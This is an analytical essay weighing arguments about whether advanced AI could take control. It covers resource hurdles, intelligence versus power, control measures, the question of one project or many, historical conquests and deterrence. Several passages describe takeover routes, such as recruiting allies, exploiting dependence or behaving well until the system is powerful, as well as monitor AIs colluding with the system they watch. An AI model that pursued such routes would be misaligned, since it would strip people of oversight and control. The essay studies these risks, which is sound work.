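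Some of these answers are stronger than others. A large data centre costs thousands of times what Truth Terminal made. The survey is a bigger problem for Ball, because nobody had to trick those employees, although a chatbot that receives a document doesn't necessarily keep it. The prison comparison is the weakest. Locked doors do hold prisoners who are much cleverer than their guards, but a prisoner who talked to millions of people outside every day and did much of their work would be harder to hold.

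In *What if superintelligence is just weak* (2026), a reply to Ball, Lermen objects that Ball has refuted only the idea of a machine that can do anything, when a machine would only have to be better than people. The first commenter on Ball's essay illustrates the objection by arguing that people build the machines that print advanced chips even though they can't predict exactly where a planet's rivers will run in fifty years, and that AIs could run the whole economy without predicting rivers any better. The same commenter accepts that a takeover is unlikely while AIs can't do every essential job, because the AIs would still need people to keep them running.

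Greater ability may not be enough to control people, however, if they have more resources. Stockfish was far better at chess than titotal, but it lost nine in ten of their games when it played without its queen.

Another reader, commenting on Lermen's post, says that Ball's hurdles would also prove that humans can't cause human extinction. The hurdles don't prove that, because governments already have the money, secrets and authority. But an AI that a government allowed to use all three would also face much lower hurdles.

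### Whether the hurdles are independent

Suppose a machine has a 30 per cent chance of clearing each of Ball's four hurdles. If the outcomes are independent, its chance of clearing all four is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8 per cent.

They are probably not independent, because nobody knows how able the machine will be, and ability would help with every hurdle. Suppose there is a one in four chance that the machine is very able and gets over any given hurdle 90 per cent of the time. Otherwise it is less able and succeeds 10 per cent of the time. Its chance at each hurdle, as judged today, is still 30 per cent:

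0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30

But its chance of getting over all four is now about 16 per cent, some twenty times higher than before:

0.25 × 0.9⁴ + 0.75 × 0.1⁴ = 0.164

Anyone who saw the machine get over the first three should also give it about a 90 per cent chance of getting over the fourth, since a less able machine would almost certainly have failed at one of the first three.

The hurdles also affect one another directly. Money can hire people who know secrets, but a machine that spends heavily and asks about secrets attracts attention, which makes the human checks stricter. If that halved its chance of clearing the last hurdle, the total would fall to about 8 per cent. These inputs are invented, so none of the totals is an estimate of the danger. But anyone as confident as Ball would need a reason to think either that the machine won't be very able or that ability wouldn't help much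 with at least one hurdle.

### Intelligence and power

One reason to doubt that greater intelligence brings control over others is that the most powerful people are seldom the cleverest. Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, recalls defining intelligence as the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. Someone pointed out that this would make Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin close behind. Patel concluded that he had defined power by mistake. He thinks power comes mostly from the authority and trust to get large numbers of people to work with you. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, although having many people like him helped Britain acquire an empire.

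Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, makes a similar case with more examples. People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Elected representatives are only slightly cleverer than their voters, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world. Elephants do not rule gnats. (The elephants are a doubtful example, since a cleverer species decides where they may live, though it has had less success with gnats.)

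A reader of Patel's essay replies that different people have different talents, whereas an AI could combine a great physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for people, in thousands of cooperating copies. This answers the point about skill but not the one about authority. When a president leaves office, the power to command the army passes to the successor the same day, regardless of how well either of them reasons, so an AI could be a better politician than both and still lack that power because it holds no office.

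Grace distinguishes the claim that whoever has more control now will have still more later from the claim that the more intelligent side will gain control over time even if it starts with much less of everything else. Grace knows of no reason to believe the second claim. It would follow if intelligence made a side's resources grow faster. If AIs held 1 per cent of the world's resources and their holdings grew by 10 per cent a year while people's grew by 3 per cent, the AIs would own more than half after about 70 years. But they would have to keep what they earned, and Grace expects the proceeds of their work to go to their human owners. In that case, however intelligent the AIs were, they would own as little after 70 years as they did at the start.

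Grace also thinks people overrate what one mind can do. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, by reputation one of the cleverest people ever. She therefore expects a machine somewhat cleverer than von Neumann to contribute a lot to one project, but not to outdo a whole society. Grace accepts that the total amount of machine thinking matters, and that AIs together as capable as a million modern civilisations could probably take over. She also guesses that AIs would be better than people at absorbing recorded knowledge and at coordinating, and she considers the danger a reasonable concern but far from certain.

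### People working with AI

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to modify one's environment. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, but their knowledge and tools let them alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore compare AI with people who are using AI, and they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than those people. Grace gives the example of an AI artist, which would work much faster than a human artist of 2015 but perhaps hardly faster than one of late 2022, who had AI tools.

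Narayanan and Kapoor describe two steps to disaster. First a capable system acquires power, and then people lose control of it. Those who fear superintelligence tend to assume that nobody can prevent the first step, so they try to give the system good values. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep it from acquiring power. They suggest regular audits, automatic cut-outs, reversible actions, and giving each system access only to what its job requires. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that many limits on a system's power are external, so it could not remove them by improving its own design.

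The comparison works well when the person contributes something. In chess, as the two acknowledge, a human working with a program can hardly do better than accept its moves. That is harmless because a chess program only plays chess. A general who lost battles whenever he overruled his planning software would be in a worse position, since his only real choice would be whether to keep using it.

The comparison also assumes that the AI is helping. If a system is working against its users, they can't count its abilities as their own. Narayanan and Kapoor propose having simpler, more reliable systems watch over the more capable ones. Whether that works depends on how large the gap in capability is, and nobody has tried it with a superintelligence. Their essay also leaves out military AI because, they say, it involves classified capabilities and needs separate study. That is reasonable in an essay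 about the economy, but armed force matters a great deal to whether anyone can take control.

### One project or many

Even if AIs did acquire power, it might not be concentrated in one of them. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) collected their blog posts arguing about this, mostly from late 2008. The economist Robin Hanson asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company that secretly uses its tools to improve its tools until it can dominate most industries. He thought the nearest real case was Douglas Engelbart, whose team publicly demonstrated the computer mouse, video conferencing and hypertext in 1968. Engelbart understood earlier than almost anyone what computers could do for the people who design them, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up.

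Hanson argued that a few key insights are rarely enough, because most tools also need thousands of small improvements, which accumulate across a large community of makers and users. He said that leaks of information and shared standards keep competitors close together, while a design that depends on a few crucial choices lets a winner pull further ahead. In a 2011 debate he said that Edinburgh had gained some advantage from being early in the Industrial Revolution but had not taken over the world.

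Yudkowsky agreed with every item on the list and added some of his own, but he thought AI would be different. He argued that intelligence depends mainly on a few deep insights and that an AI could use each improvement in itself to find the next. He compared AI projects to species, which pass genes among their own members but not to other species. Hanson took him to be predicting about sixty doublings of ability in a week, or one every 2.8 hours. Yudkowsky replied that this didn't sound right and that the early stages would take years. He said his argument would still hold if the fast stage took two years.

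AI projects have since turned out less like species than Yudkowsky expected. Narayanan and Kapoor note that one design, the transformer, has dominated the field for most of the past decade, so competing laboratories have been building on the same published idea. They also see signs that companies are sharing less than they used to.

The advantage a lead gives depends on how fast ability grows. If two projects each double their ability every six months and one is three months ahead, the leader is about 1.4 times as able as its rival. If the doubling time falls to a week, the same three-month lead amounts to 13 doublings, and the leader is about 8,000 times as able. But if leaks let the rival stay only a week behind, the leader is only twice as able. So even if Hanson is right about every technology so far, he could be wrong about AI if it improved faster than rivals could copy the improvements.

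Hanson's argument also counts only against a single winner taking over. People could still lose out without one. Hanson himself wrote that farmers displaced hunters, and that happened without any one farm ruling the world.

### Cortés and Pizarro

Small groups have occasionally conquered very large states. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa with 168 men. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, argued in the 2020 post *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* that an AI might likewise need only a modest advantage to take over.

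The Spaniards had steel, horses and guns, but these alone were not enough. In 1520 the Aztecs drove Cortés out of their capital and killed hundreds of his men. He recovered because Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs, took him in. At the final siege he had fewer than a thousand Spaniards and tens of thousands of local allies. By then smallpox had killed much of the city's population, including the emperor who had succeeded Moctezuma. In Peru an epidemic had probably killed Atahualpa's father a few years before Pizarro arrived, and Atahualpa had just won a civil war against his brother. Pizarro also knew how Cortés had taken Moctezuma captive, while Atahualpa apparently knew nothing about Mexico.

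Kokotajlo uses his third case to argue that disease wasn't essential. Afonso de Albuquerque captured the rich port of Malacca in 1511 with little more than a thousand men and no help from epidemics. However, the Portuguese mostly held ports and sea routes in the Indian Ocean and did not conquer the empires inland.

The famous conquests are also a biased sample, because people remember the ones that worked. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in 1520, led about 300 men into the interior of Florida in 1528. Eight years later, four survivors of the expedition reached Mexico.

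The conquistadors didn't need to be more intelligent than the people they conquered. This supports Lermen, since it suggests that a takeover doesn't require an enormous gap in ability. But the conquistadors' success also supports Patel and Grace, because so much of it depended on allies and luck. The allies are probably the part most relevant to AI. The Tlaxcalans thought they were using Cortés to defeat the Aztecs. They did defeat them, but ended up as subjects of Spain. An AI with few resources of its own might also find people who want its help against others.

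### Deterrence and rival AIs

The Aztecs could not strike back at Spain. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, and a would-be conqueror would have to deal with all of them. In *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani (2025) consider whether AI could let one country destroy another's nuclear forces before they could be used. They doubt it, mainly because the attacker would need to be almost certain of finding and destroying all of those forces.

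The arithmetic supports their argument. Suppose a country has 200 warheads and an attacker can stop each of them with 99 per cent reliability, independently of the others. Two would still get through on average, and the chance of stopping all 200 would be only 13 per cent. At 99.9 per cent reliability, that chance would rise to 82 per cent, which still leaves the attacker with a nearly one in five chance of losing at least one city. As with Ball's hurdles, the calculation assumes independence. A single weakness that affected every warhead at once would change the result completely, and the country could not rule one out.

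Rivals might also act before anyone had a decisive lead. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predict that states would sabotage a competitor's AI project if it seemed close to giving that competitor dominance. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. The analogy is imperfect because everyone can see a nuclear explosion, but a rival may not know how close a laboratory is to a breakthrough. The rival might then attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

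Nuclear deterrence was designed for governments, which have cities to lose, and it would restrain an AI only if the AI also had something to lose. An AI that relied on human technicians and power stations would have a great deal to lose in a nuclear war, but less once it could maintain its own equipment. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Michael Vermeer and two colleagues at the research organisation RAND (2025) list the ability to survive without human maintenance among those an AI would need to wipe out humanity. They found that extinction would be very hard to bring about, partly because people are numerous, adaptable and widely scattered, but they could not rule it out. This finding is less reassuring about the risk of an AI taking control, since that would not require killing everyone.

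Other AIs of nearly equal ability might be a better check on the strongest AI than missiles, and people could use some of them to watch it. Lermen considers this defence weak because the watchers might cooperate with it. That seems more likely if they are copies of it than if different companies trained them for different purposes. Lermen also says that competition would push an AI to act quickly, before a rival overtook it. If so, rivals might provoke an attempt to take control, but they would also make it more likely to come too early and fail.

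### Control that people hand over

Deterrence doesn't stop an AI that people have put in charge. Lermen compares today's AI to a tiger cub, whose owner should ask whether it could kill him in a year. He imagines a future with a billion robots, in which AI runs the armed forces, the media, the laboratories and most businesses, perhaps with some human supervision. An AI in that position wouldn't face the obstacles Ball describes, because its work would already give it money, secrets and official approval.

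Ball has a similar worry. He imagines American infrastructure and large organisations depending so heavily on a future model, Claude 10, that people can hardly picture life without it. Anthropic then trains Claude 11 on data full of evidence of that dependence. Ball says nobody knows how much harder it would be to give the new model good values. In the interview with Wiblin, he seemed more concerned about people gradually losing control than about any model going rogue. He also suggested that a power-seeking AI would probably create enormous economic value instead of staging an uprising, because corporations are the most successful conquerors of the modern era.

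That suggestion weakens his own argument. A profitable company can raise capital, hire people who know how its competitors work and obtain permits without hiding anything. So the four hurdles would obstruct a secret plot much more than they would obstruct a successful business. Patel likewise expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in normal capitalist ways, without any single AI outthinking the world.

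Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to require a system to perform well on less important decisions long before they trust it with important ones. Their best evidence comes from self-driving cars. Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, leads the industry, while its more aggressive competitor Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. They admit that social media went differently, because it was much harder to show which product had caused which harm.

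A system that behaved well only until it had enough power to stop would also have a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor know this argument and regard deception as an engineering problem. They point out that developers can examine a system's internals, and that better AI also makes deception easier to detect. But they acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception. They also don't expect people to approve every decision, since the reviewer tends to approve without checking or the organisation loses out to a less careful competitor.

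People have lost power this way before. In thirteenth-century Egypt, Sultan al-Salih Ayyub built a corps of Mamluks, enslaved soldiers trained from youth to be loyal to him. He died in 1249, and the next year they killed his son and heir. Mamluk sultans then ruled Egypt for more than 250 years. Unlike current AI systems, the Mamluks could hold property and feed themselves. But their master had already given them weapons and training, so they didn't have to conquer Egypt from outside.

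Giving work to an AI is safer if people can take the work back. That becomes harder as staff retire and nobody learns to do their jobs, which could happen even if the AI had no wish for power. A government could find out how dependent it had become by switching its AI systems off for a day and seeing what still worked, much as hospitals test their emergency generators.
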